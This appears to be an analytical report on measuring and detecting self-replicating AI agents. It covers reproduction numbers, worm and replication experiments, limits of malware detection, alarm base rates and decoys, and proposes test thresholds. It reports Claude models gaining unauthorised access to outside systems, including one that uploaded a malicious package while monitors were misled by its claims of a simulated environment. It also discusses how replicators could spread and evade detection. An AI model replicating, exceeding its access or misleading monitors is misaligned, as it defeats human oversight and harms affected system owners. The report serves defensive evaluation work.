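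Cheap household devices have the best count of any group, because 华尔街见闻 reports that the Kimwolf botnet had infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them of this kind. But a replicator as large as the model that Anthropic split across TV boxes has to compromise 15 devices to make one new copy. Those boxes were on one local network, whereas few homes have 15 of them, and a model split between homes would probably run even more slowly.

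Splitting a model also makes each copy fragile. Each box held only two of the model's layers, so losing one box would stop the copy unless another held the same layers. If every box had a 1% chance of removal each day, a copy without spares would have a 14% chance of losing at least one that day. The network could survive the loss of many devices only if copies kept replacing their missing parts.

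### The finished-outbreak trap

Guan's worm spread from one starting machine to 20.4 others on average. Including the original, 21.4 copies had made 20.4 new ones, or 0.95 each. A reader might conclude that R was just under 1 and the worm was about to die out.

The average number of children per copy in a finished outbreak can't show whether a worm spread explosively or barely at all, because it is just under 1 for every outbreak that begins with one copy. Each copy except the first has exactly one parent, so *N* copies have *N* − 1 children between them, and the average is 1 − 1/*N*. For the 359,000 machines infected by Code Red, it is 0.999997.

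The average outbreak size cannot be used to check the false estimate of R, because the estimate was calculated from it. A branching process with an R of 0.953 has an average total size of 1/(1 − 0.953), or about 21 copies, which necessarily matches what Guan's team found. The variation between runs can be used instead. If R had been 0.953 and successes had come at random, about 39% of runs would have produced no copies, or about six of the 15 trials that Guan and colleagues ran. They report 20.4 new machines, plus or minus 3.2, and that spread is far too narrow for six trials to have failed at the start.

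A sound estimate must use the early generations, when most machines are still free. Testers should watch each early copy for the same length of time and include those that had no children. A copy that started an hour before the experiment ended provides almost no evidence of how many children it would have had.

Guan's experiment could not provide R for the outside world, because nobody was removing copies. It could provide a rate of reproduction, which would have to be multiplied by an average lifetime estimated from another source. If an early copy made one new copy every two days, R would be 5 if copies lasted ten days on average and 0.5 if they lasted one day.

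### Why the worm's growth began in a straight line

Guan and colleagues report that the number of infected machines grew linearly at first and then more slowly. The basic model of a worm predicts exponential early growth. Linear growth means that the total number of new infections per day stayed roughly constant while the number of copies grew, so each copy infected fewer machines per day on average. For example, if two machines are infected per day both when there are two copies and when there are ten, the average has dropped from 1 infection per copy per day to 0.2.

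Growth was plausibly linear because every copy shared one pool of processors. If that pool was fully occupied, ten copies could do no more reasoning in total than two, and the linear growth would reflect the laboratory's equipment. A worm running on stolen processors would gain capacity each time it took over a machine with a graphics processor. Its growth could therefore be exponential, but the rate would depend on those machines rather than on the total number infected.

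The worm's coordination may also have limited its spread. Agents reserved each machine before attacking it so that no other agent would duplicate the work. In a network of 33 machines, a dozen agents could soon reserve most of the remaining targets. Reservations cannot easily explain the behaviour of the first few copies, which ran when nearly every machine was free, and they would matter much less in a large network.

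Differences between the machines would have more lasting effects. Copies tend to compromise the easiest machines first, so each copy's chance of success may decline as the number of copies rises. Real networks also contain a mix of easy and difficult machines, so if these differences were the cause, an R measured on the first day would be too high for the rest of the outbreak.

A delay before new copies became productive could produce a similar curve, because the original agent would have done most of the attacking in the meantime. The worm passed on its list of remaining targets, which saved new copies some work, but some machines could be taken over only with a password found on another machine. If a delay was the cause, the straight line would bend upwards later in a large enough network.

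The experiment's logs could separate some of these explanations. If the number of attempts per copy per hour fell as the worm spread, the likely causes are the shared pool of processors and the reservations. If that number held steady while the success rate fell, the remaining machines were harder to infect. Repeating the experiment with twice as many processors would show how much the pool mattered. Until someone does this, the linear growth is poor grounds for reassurance, because Code Red also grew linearly until its second version corrected a small flaw.

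### Copies that differ from their parents

The formula uses the same value of *p* for every generation, which assumes that each copy is as good at replicating as its parent. In Palisade's test, the success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% and then 6%. Suppose each copy reaches ten suitable machines before it is removed. R is then 1.9 for the original, 0.9 for its copies and 0.6 for the copies those make. On average, the original leads to 1.9 copies in the first generation, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. If the rate stays at 6%, the line dies out after about seven copies, including the original.

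Anyone who tested only the first hop would have predicted exponential growth. With 240 attempts per copy, *v* must exceed 2.2% for exponential growth at the first-hop rate, and 6.9% at the third-hop rate. The third-hop figure is the better guide to a long outbreak, but the targets also changed from hop to hop, so inherited faults may explain only part of the decline in the rate.

Inherited knowledge can raise R. In Anthropic's experiment with notes, the small model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to 华尔街见闻. If each copy reached two suitable machines and setting up the model were the only obstacle, R would start at 0.9 and rise to between 1.2 and 1.7. The line of copies would probably shrink at first, and might die out before the notes became useful. The researchers also gave the small model Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser, but this did not help because the small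 model failed to produce useful questions.

An average R below 1 can mislead even when no copy improves. Suppose five copies have clean installations and an R of 1.6, and five have faulty ones and an R of 0.2. The average R is 0.9. If every copy passes on its own condition, the next generation has eight clean copies and one faulty one, and the generation after that has about 13 copies, nearly all clean. The population shrinks once and then grows at a rate approaching 60% per generation. Testers therefore need to know whether copies inherit their parent's chance of success, which they can find out by recording each copy's parent.

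### A vulnerable population that changes

Models of conventional worms start with a fixed number of vulnerable machines because the worm's author chooses its attack methods in advance. An AI worm can learn new methods while it spreads. Guan and colleagues tested theirs on three additional machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm could look up published information about the flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%).

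For such a worm, *v* rises whenever someone publishes a new flaw and falls as owners patch it. Suppose *v* is normally 0.5%, which gives an R of 0.4 in the first worked example. A new flaw then exposes another 2% of machines, and each month owners patch half of those still exposed. R jumps to about 2 and stays above 1 for roughly six weeks. A worm that could barely survive between disclosures might grow rapidly after each one, so an R measured in a quiet month would be misleading.

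Spreading can make more machines vulnerable. Copies of Guan's worm shared the passwords they found, so a password from one machine could open another that the worm had no other way to enter. *v* then increases with the number of infected machines, at least for a while, and an estimate from the start of the outbreak is too low. The worm could also try to retake a machine that its owner had cleaned. Patching one flaw may not prevent this, because the worm can look for another way in.

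Defenders can still lower all three factors. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic's researchers suggested pushing R below 1, as public health authorities do with a disease, and mentions a British law against weak default passwords on connected devices. Such a law lowers *v* gradually, as people replace their devices. Internet providers might act sooner by shortening a copy's life, since a TV box that suddenly sends several gigabytes is easy to notice.

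### Anthropic's doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator running on household devices "may be slow", with a doubling time of days. They probably base this on the speed of their TV boxes. 虎嗅网 reported a range of 71 to 150 hours for setting up a model on a new device. At 0.39 tokens per second, a box would write almost exactly 100,000 tokens in 71 hours and about 210,000 in 150 hours. The range therefore looks calculated from the amount of text the model would have to produce rather than observed.

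If every copy took that long to make another, always succeeded and never disappeared, the population would double every three to six days. Failures slow growth. If a share *p* of attempts succeeds and each attempt takes a time *T*, the population grows by a factor of 1 + *p* in each period *T*, so the doubling time is *T* × ln 2/ln(1 + *p*). With the 45% success rate of the first generation in the notes experiment, the doubling time is between 5.5 and 12 days.

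Removal slows growth further and can stop it. At 45% success per 71 hours, a copy makes about 0.15 new copies a day. The population shrinks if the removal rate is higher than that, which means copies last less than a week on average.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a copy. Preparing 15 boxes one after another at 71 hours each would take 44 days. A doubling time of days is plausible only if the agent can reuse its work on identical boxes, several copies cooperate, or the model fits on one device. Anthropic's test of spreading does not settle this, because the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The simulated devices were too small for it. That server was a single point of failure, so the test could not measure how independent copies would grow.

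An AI replicator can take days to double its population even on fast hardware. Suppose copying takes only an hour on fast processors, but suitable machines are so rare that each copy makes an average of two more in a mean lifetime of ten days. With constant rates of copying and removal, R is 2 and the population doubles about every seven days. Screening targets faster could shorten the doubling time a great deal, but faster processors would hardly affect it.

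### The forecast of 100,000 rogue instances

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, gives figures for how such a population might grow. In early 2026, a developer creates the first AI able to replicate without human control. The first wave of rogue replication begins about six months later, after the release of a sufficiently capable open-weight model, and reaches about 100,000 instances by November. About 70% of them try to earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare, 7% pursue miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. The total rises to about a million in early 2027.

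Growing from one copy to 100,000 between the beginning of July and the beginning of November takes nearly 17 doublings, or one every 7.4 days. With an average lifetime of ten days and constant rates, R would have to be about 1.9. But in the scenario, people also deliberately launch many of the instances and give them starting money. If people launched 1,000 a day and R were only 0.9, each launch would lead to an average of ten copies, including the first, and each copy would run for an average of ten days. The population would level off at 100,000, but it would die out if people stopped launching new copies. A count of rogue instances therefore cannot show whether R is above 1 unless investigators know how many of them people launched.

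Palisade published its three-hop chain in May 2026, so the scenario was roughly right about when the ability to self-replicate would appear, at least in prepared conditions. But by early December nobody appeared to have publicly reported even a small self-sustaining population of AI replicators outside a test.

Another kind of replicator, the personality self-replicator, may arrive sooner. A commenter in the online discussion *personality self replicators* gave even odds of seeing one by the end of 2026, and expected them to fill almost immediately any niche that could support a few of them. If that happened, counting them would measure the size of the niche but provide little information about the original R. Once a population stops growing, each copy replaces itself once on average, however quickly its ancestors spread.

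A lack of public reports is strong evidence against a population of 100,000 but weak evidence against a small one. Suppose each copy had one chance in 10,000 per week of leading to a public report. A population of 100,000 would produce about ten reports a week, so four weeks without a report would be almost impossible. The chance of four weeks without a report would be about 2% with 10,000 copies and 67% with 1,000. A few hundred copies could be running unnoticed on neglected servers, and their R could be above or below 1.

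## What malware detection theory allows

To find a few hundred rogue copies among millions of machines, defenders need a way to tell them from ordinary software. Fred Cohen proved in 1984 that no program can always correctly identify computer viruses, and the argument extends to almost anything a program can do, including starting a copy of a language model. The proof doesn't rule out imperfect detectors. In practice, the bigger problem is that replicators would be very rare and would look much like normal AI work, so nearly all alarms would be false.

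### A program that contradicts its detector

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as any program that spreads by modifying other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The definition doesn't mention harm. One of Cohen's examples is a virus that asks the user's permission before compressing a program to save disk space and attaching a copy of itself.

He had published the proof three years earlier, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). It assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

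1. Suppose a detector D can examine any program, always finishes, and always says correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program P that runs D on P's own code.
3. If D declares P a virus, P does nothing more. It infects no other program, so it is not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D declares P clean, P infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

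Both possible answers are wrong, so D cannot be right about every program. The proof doesn't depend on how D works, so a cleverer detector would have the same problem. But the proof shows only that D is wrong about P, and D could still be right about every program anyone has written.

Evans proves the same result differently in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. The proof takes any program, prevents it from changing other files, and adds an infection routine at the end. The combined program is a virus if and only if the original program finishes, because the routine runs only after that. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s. Rice's theorem generalizes this impossibility to nearly every question about what a program does.

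In *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988), Adleman made the subject more formal by treating a virus as a function that turns programs into infected programs. Cohen had proved that every detector misclassifies some program, but someone could then update the detector to recognise that program. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White described a single virus that no algorithm, including any updated detector, can detect without also raising false alarms.

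These proofs allow programs of any length. In 2003 Spinellis considered a known virus of limited length. Detecting such a virus is possible, but it can still take far too long. His example is a virus that carries a logical formula with *N* yes-or-no variables. Each generation tries one combination of values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. To tell whether a given file could be a descendant of this virus, a detector may have to find out whether any of the 2ᴺ combinations makes the formula true. With 60 variables, there are more than a billion billion combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of other hard problems, and nobody has found such a method.

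Spinellis also shows how accepting a few errors removes the difficulty. A detector could flag every file with the virus's basic structure, without checking whether the formula can be true. It would run quickly and miss no copies. Its only false alarms would be files that resemble the virus but could not have descended from it, which are very rare in practice.

### What the proofs leave possible

Recognising a known sample is easy in principle. Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, and commercial scanners have long relied on patterns taken from known viruses, which help only after someone has discovered the virus.

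Defenders can also watch what a program does for a limited time. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that must decide whether to let programs run. If the rule is that a program must never take a forbidden action, watching will eventually reveal every violation, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program. If the rule only covers what the program does within a time limit, the gatekeeper can always decide by running the program in isolation until the limit. In the worst case, a checker that is never wrong can't be much faster than running the program this way.

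Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs to see how often this matters for ordinary programs. Of these, 1.6% took the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of violators and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no violators of any length. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". Random programs are a poor model of AI agents, which can work for hours, so a test's time limit has to suit the behaviour being tested. An hour would be long enough to see most of Palisade's replications, but far too short for a household device that needs at least 71 hours to set up a copy.

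A limited test can't rule out behaviour that starts only under some later condition. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list detecting such trigger-based behaviour among the undecidable problems of malware analysis, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Similarly, an agent that doesn't copy itself during a test might still do so later under other conditions.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it sees every action and can stop the forbidden ones, even though nobody could have predicted from the program's text whether it would attempt them. A company could use such a monitor to ensure that no weights file leaves a certain storage system without approval. A ban on replication is harder to enforce because each step, such as copying a file or starting a server, is routine.

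Another option is to reject any program that a checker cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier that screens small extension programs before they run inside an operating system's core. The verifier rejects some safe programs, which is acceptable because programmers can rewrite them. Cohen called isolation the only provably safe policy at the time, but he thought it unacceptable for people who wanted to share their work.

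Finally, defenders can accept errors. Cohen was willing to flag many harmless programs and miss some viruses if that caught a large number of viruses. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules based on meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to and the assumed adversary. They prove that a guard for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes if every possible output can occur. Their theorem sets no minimum on how often those mistakes happen in use, and an error rate of one in a billion would be compatible with every proof described here.

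### Whether the results carry over to AI

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that the limits on malware detection also apply to AI agents. Rice's theorem applies to properties of a system's behavior, and safety is one of them. An agent with a command line can also run ordinary programs, including one like Cohen's P, so no procedure can be right about every agent that somebody might build.

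AI agents are in one way harder to judge than viruses. An analyst can look for the copying routine in a virus, but a model's weights are numbers, and none of them is an instruction to copy anything. Whether an agent replicates depends on its weights, harness, prompt and surroundings together. In Palisade's tests, one model's refusal rate varied widely from one target to another.

Cohen's formal definition of a virus is relative to a particular machine, and he showed that any finite sequence of symbols is a virus on some machine. By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to ask whether an AI model can replicate without specifying the environment. *Formalization of malware through process calculi* (2009) describes an algorithm that takes a program and a description of the system around it, and checks whether the program can replicate there. Researchers can test different programs on a fixed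 system or test how well different systems resist a known virus, and both approaches would suit AI agents.

The theory applies less well to a replicator made of several parts. *Computer Viruses* (2019), a later paper with the same main title as Cohen's, finds that existing definitions do not adequately describe viruses whose infected form is spread over several files. AI replicators are usually spread out this way, because the weights, harness and prompt are separate files. A scanner that examined each file alone might miss the replicator and find only a popular model, a common coding tool and a page of text.

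Real computers are finite, which is an argument against applying the proofs to AI, but a weak one in practice. A finite machine must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so its behaviour is predictable in principle. However, Evans gives the example of a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, too many for anyone to run it through. That number has more than 39,000 digits, not the 81 that Evans gives.

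A better argument is that the proofs concern exact answers, which are rarely useful for a language model. The model picks each word at random according to probabilities that are rarely exactly zero, so almost any agent with a command line has some tiny chance of issuing the commands that copy it. The answer to "Could it ever replicate?" is therefore usually yes, which doesn't distinguish a dangerous agent from a harmless one. Testers need to know how often an agent replicates, and they can estimate that from repeated trials without solving an undecidable problem.

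Some of the proofs also assume a machine that carries out instructions perfectly and never runs out of time or memory. Amer and colleagues warn that an agent that reads and follows documents does not necessarily meet that assumption. Palisade's agents did not meet it, since they often failed to start a server.

The results matter most for the Beijing scientists' demand that developers show, by proof if possible, that their systems will not cross the red line. No general procedure can certify every safe agent while rejecting every unsafe one. A developer could still prove something about a restricted system, such as an agent on a machine with no network connection.

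The proofs matter much less for detecting replication that has already begun. Some of Cohen's viruses took up less than 100 bytes, whereas an AI replicator has to obtain gigabytes of weights and keep processors busy. A more serious obstacle is that detecting illegitimate copying requires knowing which copying is legitimate. Cohen illustrated this with compilers, the programs that turn source code into software a machine can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, although programmers do this for good reasons. Similarly, AI companies and their customers install and copy models every day.

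### One true alarm in a hundred

Suppose 100 of 10 million machines contain a replicator, and a detector flags 99% of the infected machines (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the others. It raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. At an hour per alarm, checking them all would take one person about five years.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add one true alarm. Making half of the alarms genuine would require cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. If 100,000 machines were infected, about 91% of the original detector's alarms would be genuine, but the warning would come late.

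A second signal can help a lot if uninfected machines rarely trigger both signals. The table starts with the same 100 infected machines and shows what remains after each additional check.

| Check | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| A second detector of the same quality, with unrelated errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| A second detector that also flags 20% of the false alarms | 98 | 2,000 | 5% |
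| A chain of three flagged machines | 24 | 20 | 55% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the errors are related. For AI they probably would be, because an engineer who sets up a model causes a large transfer, a busy processor and a new inference server at once. Three detectors that looked for these signs would all wrongly flag the same machine. Multiplying their error rates as if the errors were independent would make the combination look far more reliable than it is.

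Investigators could also look for copies that made copies of their own, as a replicator's do. For example, a flagged machine might have sent files to a second flagged machine, which then sent files to a third. A company that installs a model on 50 servers usually doesn't produce this pattern, because it sends the model from one central place and the servers don't pass it on.

The last row assumes that half of the replicators have made a copy and that half of those copies have made another, so 25 infected machines start such a chain. The detector flags all three machines in about 24 of these chains. The row also assumes that 20% of the 10,000 falsely flagged machines sent files to another flagged machine, and that 1% of those recipients did the same, which produces 20 false chains. More than half of the remaining alarms are therefore genuine. Most replicators no longer trigger their own alarm,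 but investigators can trace others from each confirmed chain. Waiting for a chain delays the alarm by two generations, which might be two hours for a replicator like Palisade's and a week or more for one on household devices.

Cohen proposed a simpler form of tracing in 1984. A system would keep a list of every user who had affected each file and treat users who appeared on unusually many lists as suspicious. None of the systems he examined even recorded who owned a program that another user was running.

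Defenders could also watch the total number of alarms instead of investigating each one. If false alarms occur independently, a total of 10,000 typically varies by about 100 between scans. The 99 true alarms would be hard to distinguish from that variation, but 500 infected machines would add about 495 alarms and stand out clearly. This works only if the number of false alarms is otherwise steady, and the release of a popular open-weight model could add thousands in a day.

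### What defenders can observe

A file fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file's contents, which in practice identifies that exact file. How much a match reveals depends on who is supposed to have the file. If a company found a file with the fingerprint of its closed model on a stranger's server, that would be strong evidence of exfiltration, since no customer should have the weights. A match for a public model proves almost nothing, because a copy downloaded by a person has the same fingerprint as one downloaded by an agent.

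Large transfers have the same weakness outside a company's boundary, because engineers routinely download models, and film studios and hospitals also move files of that size.

Unusual hardware use is informative only where the owner knows what is usual. In a data centre full of AI work, a busy graphics processor is normal, so it is a weak signal. The signal is stronger on a machine that should be idle at night, or on a TV box, which would not normally run a language model. Owners notice such activity more easily than outsiders, who would need access to the machine's records.

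Decoy machines avoid much of this ambiguity. They do no real work, so nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to them and few innocent events trigger an alarm. Suppose one in a thousand of the machines that a replicator tries is a decoy. A copy that tries 240 machines has a 21% chance of touching at least one decoy, and the chance that at least one of ten such copies does so is 91%. A few decoys could therefore reveal a growing population while it was still small, provided they were among the machines that replicators tried.

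Human criminals and conventional worms also break into machines, so an intrusion on a decoy is not evidence of AI replication. Defenders can see whether the intruder installs a working model only if the decoy has hardware that can run one. A thousand decoys with one A100 each would cost between $9 million and $18 million a year at Palisade's prices. Defenders could use many cheap decoys to notice intruders and a few expensive ones to find out what the intruders install.

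Monitoring unused internet addresses is cheaper and covers more of the internet. Researchers counted Code Red's victims by monitoring a block that held one in every 256 internet addresses. Software that tried one random address a second would reach such a block about every four minutes. However, security researchers and criminals also scan the internet, so a probe shows only that somebody is looking for machines. This method also misses software that searches only nearby machines. The worm that Guan and colleagues built scanned a single company network, and a monitor elsewhere would not have detected it.

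Most red lines are about permission, which none of these instruments measures. Asking the owner of a suspicious machine whether anybody installed the model is slow, but it adds information the other signals lack. In terms of the table, the owner's answer is a second detector whose errors are largely unrelated to those of a traffic monitor.

### Searching 141,000 test runs

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for rare events in the transcripts of about 141,000 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. None involved self-replication. The models were trying to solve exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

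The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 141 other transcripts by mistake along with those six, few enough for people to read. Anthropic searched only runs that might have had internet access, which made the events far less rare in the material it examined.

That choice also caused Anthropic's scan to miss an incident. The scan left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access as well. The company came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A detector's sensitivity applies only to what it scans, so a detector that catches 99% of incidents but scans only three-quarters of the runs finds about 74% of all incidents.

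Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, much rarer than the replicators in the earlier example. Even after the first stage removed 98% of the transcripts, a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have raised about 9,200 false alarms. This search is practical only if further checks are cheap, and AI reviewers have made them much cheaper.

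It is reassuring that the search found all four known incidents, but four is too few to test it well. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than roughly 47% of them. The true figure may be much higher. Anthropic could measure it better by hiding a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Anyone who reports finding no replicator should run a similar check.

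Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, because they relied on the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. A detector for replication should therefore give more weight to an agent's actions than to the agent's description of them.

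Outsiders reacted to that package much faster than Anthropic did. Fifteen machines installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically test new packages in isolation. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic learned of the incident only when it searched its transcripts.

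## Choosing the metrics and setting the threshold

A detector can find only copies that already exist, so a threshold meant to prevent replication has to rest mainly on what testers measure before then. The table rates seven candidate metrics against the criteria for a good metric. The ratings are judgements, and someone else could reasonably rate several of the candidates one step higher or lower.

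| Metric | Tracks the danger | Two teams would agree | Early warning | Hard to game | When it can be read | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at making a working copy | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Before release | Depends on the harness and on what the testers provide |
| Bytes exfiltrated | Fair, for closed models only | Good | Good | Fair | In use | Compression shrinks the files; public weights never cross the boundary |
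| Coverage ratio | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Before release or in use | Savings and stolen machines can replace income |
| Survival time under search | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | In use | Depends on how hard the defenders look |
| Success retained from hop to hop | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Before release | Few runs reach the later hops, and targets differ |
| R in a stated test network | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Before release | Real networks have other defences and fewer suitable machines |
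| Doubling time in the wild | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | After an outbreak | Counts are incomplete, and people may be launching copies |

A model's success at making a working copy of itself is the natural first filter because measuring it before release takes few resources. A high score doesn't show that the copies would spread, but a model that can't make a working copy is unlikely to become a replicator.

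Measuring how much of the success rate is retained from one hop to the next covers some of what the first filter misses, but it takes many runs. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B kept about 73% of its success rate between the second hop and the third. That figure is based on only ten and six successes, so its 95% range runs from 27% to 193%, and the later copies might have been much worse than the earlier ones or much better. Testers should also give every generation the same mix of targets, because otherwise they can't tell whether a drop in success comes from faulty copies or harder machines.

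R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, comes closest to measuring what people fear when it is estimated in a test network, provided the testers publish the number of machines, the share that are vulnerable and able to run the model, the defences, and the rate at which they remove copies. Suppose every copy has the same chance of being shut down each hour, and the testers count how many new copies each early copy makes before it is shut down. If 100 early copies made 120 new ones between them, the estimate of R would be 1.2, with a 95% range of about 0.9 to 1.5. Random lifetimes make the number of new copies vary a lot, so the testers would need to track about 250 early copies to show that an R of 1.2 was above 1.

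Bytes exfiltrated and survival time under search measure a company's defences as much as its model. They suit a developer that runs its own closed models and can test its response. The coverage ratio is currently the weakest candidate for a threshold, because a copy on a stolen machine doesn't need to earn any money.

### What a run of failures proves

GPT-5 made no working copy in the 47 runs it did not refuse, and Air and colleagues report its success rate as 0%. Its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it fails all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 47 runs, this chance is 5% when *p* is 6.2% and smaller when *p* is higher, so 6.2% is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

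The rule of three gives nearly the same answer with less work. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For GPT-5, the limit is 3/47, or 6.4%. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs, so its limit is about 3.5%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, failed in all 25 runs, so its limit is about 12% by the rule of three and 11% by the exact equation.

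Small counts also make models hard to rank. Claude Opus 4 made two copies in 36 runs and GPT-5 made none in 47, but this difference could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good at replicating and made two copies between them, Opus 4 would have made both about 19% of the time.

The next table gives the number of runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a success rate is below a given value.

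| To show a rate below | With no successes | With one success | With two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 runs | 46 runs | 61 runs |
| 5% | 59 runs | 93 runs | 124 runs |
| 1% | 299 runs | 473 runs | 628 runs |

Testers have to choose the row and column before they start. If they add runs after every success until the figures look right, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The cost of 300 runs is not a serious obstacle. If each run lasted an hour and used two machines at Palisade's price of $5–8 per machine-hour, the total would be $3,000–4,800. Refusals would raise the cost, since getting 300 usable runs from a model that refused 62% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did at the first hop, would take about 790 attempts.

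A developer should expect to fail such a test unless the model's success rate is far below the limit. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it would complete 299 runs without a success only 22% of the time. With a true rate of 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. The design that allows two successes makes models below the limit more likely to pass, but it takes twice as many runs.

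Testing many models causes the opposite error. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests ten such models, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The company should therefore report every version it tested, including those that failed.

All these figures assume that each run has the same chance of success. Palisade gave the Claude and GPT models seven prompts that presented the task differently. If GPT-5's 47 runs were spread evenly, each prompt had about seven runs, and seven failures in seven runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% for that prompt. Someone who wanted copies of a model would keep using whichever prompt worked best. Testers should find that prompt in a trial round and then do the full number of new runs with it.

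A score of zero also doesn't show how far the runs got. GPT-5 often copied the weights before it failed, and GPT-5.4, released seven months later, produced a working copy in a third of its runs. Tracking progress through the steps can therefore provide a warning while the final score is still zero.

### An illustrative threshold

The following levels are an illustration. No government or company has adopted them, and the values are open to argument.

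| Level | What the testers look for | Value | What might follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sets up a working copy, of its own model or another, on a machine or in a container that it can already access | 10% of runs | Testers run the Level 2 test |
| 2 | The agent gains access to the machine itself and leaves a working copy of a model that has reached Level 1 | 10% of runs | Closed model: the company tests its limits on outgoing traffic against the model. Open-weight model: an outside team repeats the test before release |
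| 3 | An agent running on a copy of a copy does the same, without human help | 10% of runs | The developer does not publish the weights, and runs the model only where monitors can block its actions |
| 4 | Copies spread through a stated test network with ordinary defences and removal | R of 0.2 | The developer runs the model only on isolated machines |
| Event | A copy outside any test has made another working copy without permission | One confirmed case | Developers, hosting companies and authorities share the alert and trace the copies |

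The 10% threshold is a round number, but a copy with that success rate will, on average, replace itself if it reaches ten suitable machines before its removal.

The Level 4 threshold is set well below an R of 1 because R can rise quickly from one model to the next. With everything else fixed, R is proportional to the success rate. On Palisade's task, that rate rose about fivefold in the three months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An increase of that size could take R from 0.2 to 1.

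A model clears any of the first three levels if its results rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, and crosses it if they rule out a rate of 10% or less. Any other result is undecided, and the developer has to treat the level as crossed until further runs give a clear result. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Beijing scientists wanted, and gives them a reason to pay for enough runs.

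### Where the published results fall

No published test has shown a system at Level 3 or Level 4. The table lists the highest level each result supports and the missing measurement that could raise that level.

| Result | Level | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2025: Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | Success when the agent has to gain access itself |
| Palisade: Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | Success rates at the second and third hops |
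| Palisade: Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | More runs at the third hop |
| Palisade: Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen | 2 | Success of the copies it leaves behind |
| Guan and colleagues: the worm | 2, by combining two tests | Generations that rely on models their parents installed, and a removal rate |
| Anthropic: GLM-5.2 | 1 | Spread among devices that require a login, with the directing model on a captured machine |

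The two Fudan models succeeded in seven trials out of ten, which is enough to cross Level 1. The agents in the 2024 study crossed it too. For most of the other systems in the 2025 study, ten trials are too few to determine whether they crossed it. The much smaller Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in three trials out of ten, which is inconclusive. Ten failures are also inconclusive, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The study therefore doesn't show that any of the 21 systems that never replicated is below Level 1.

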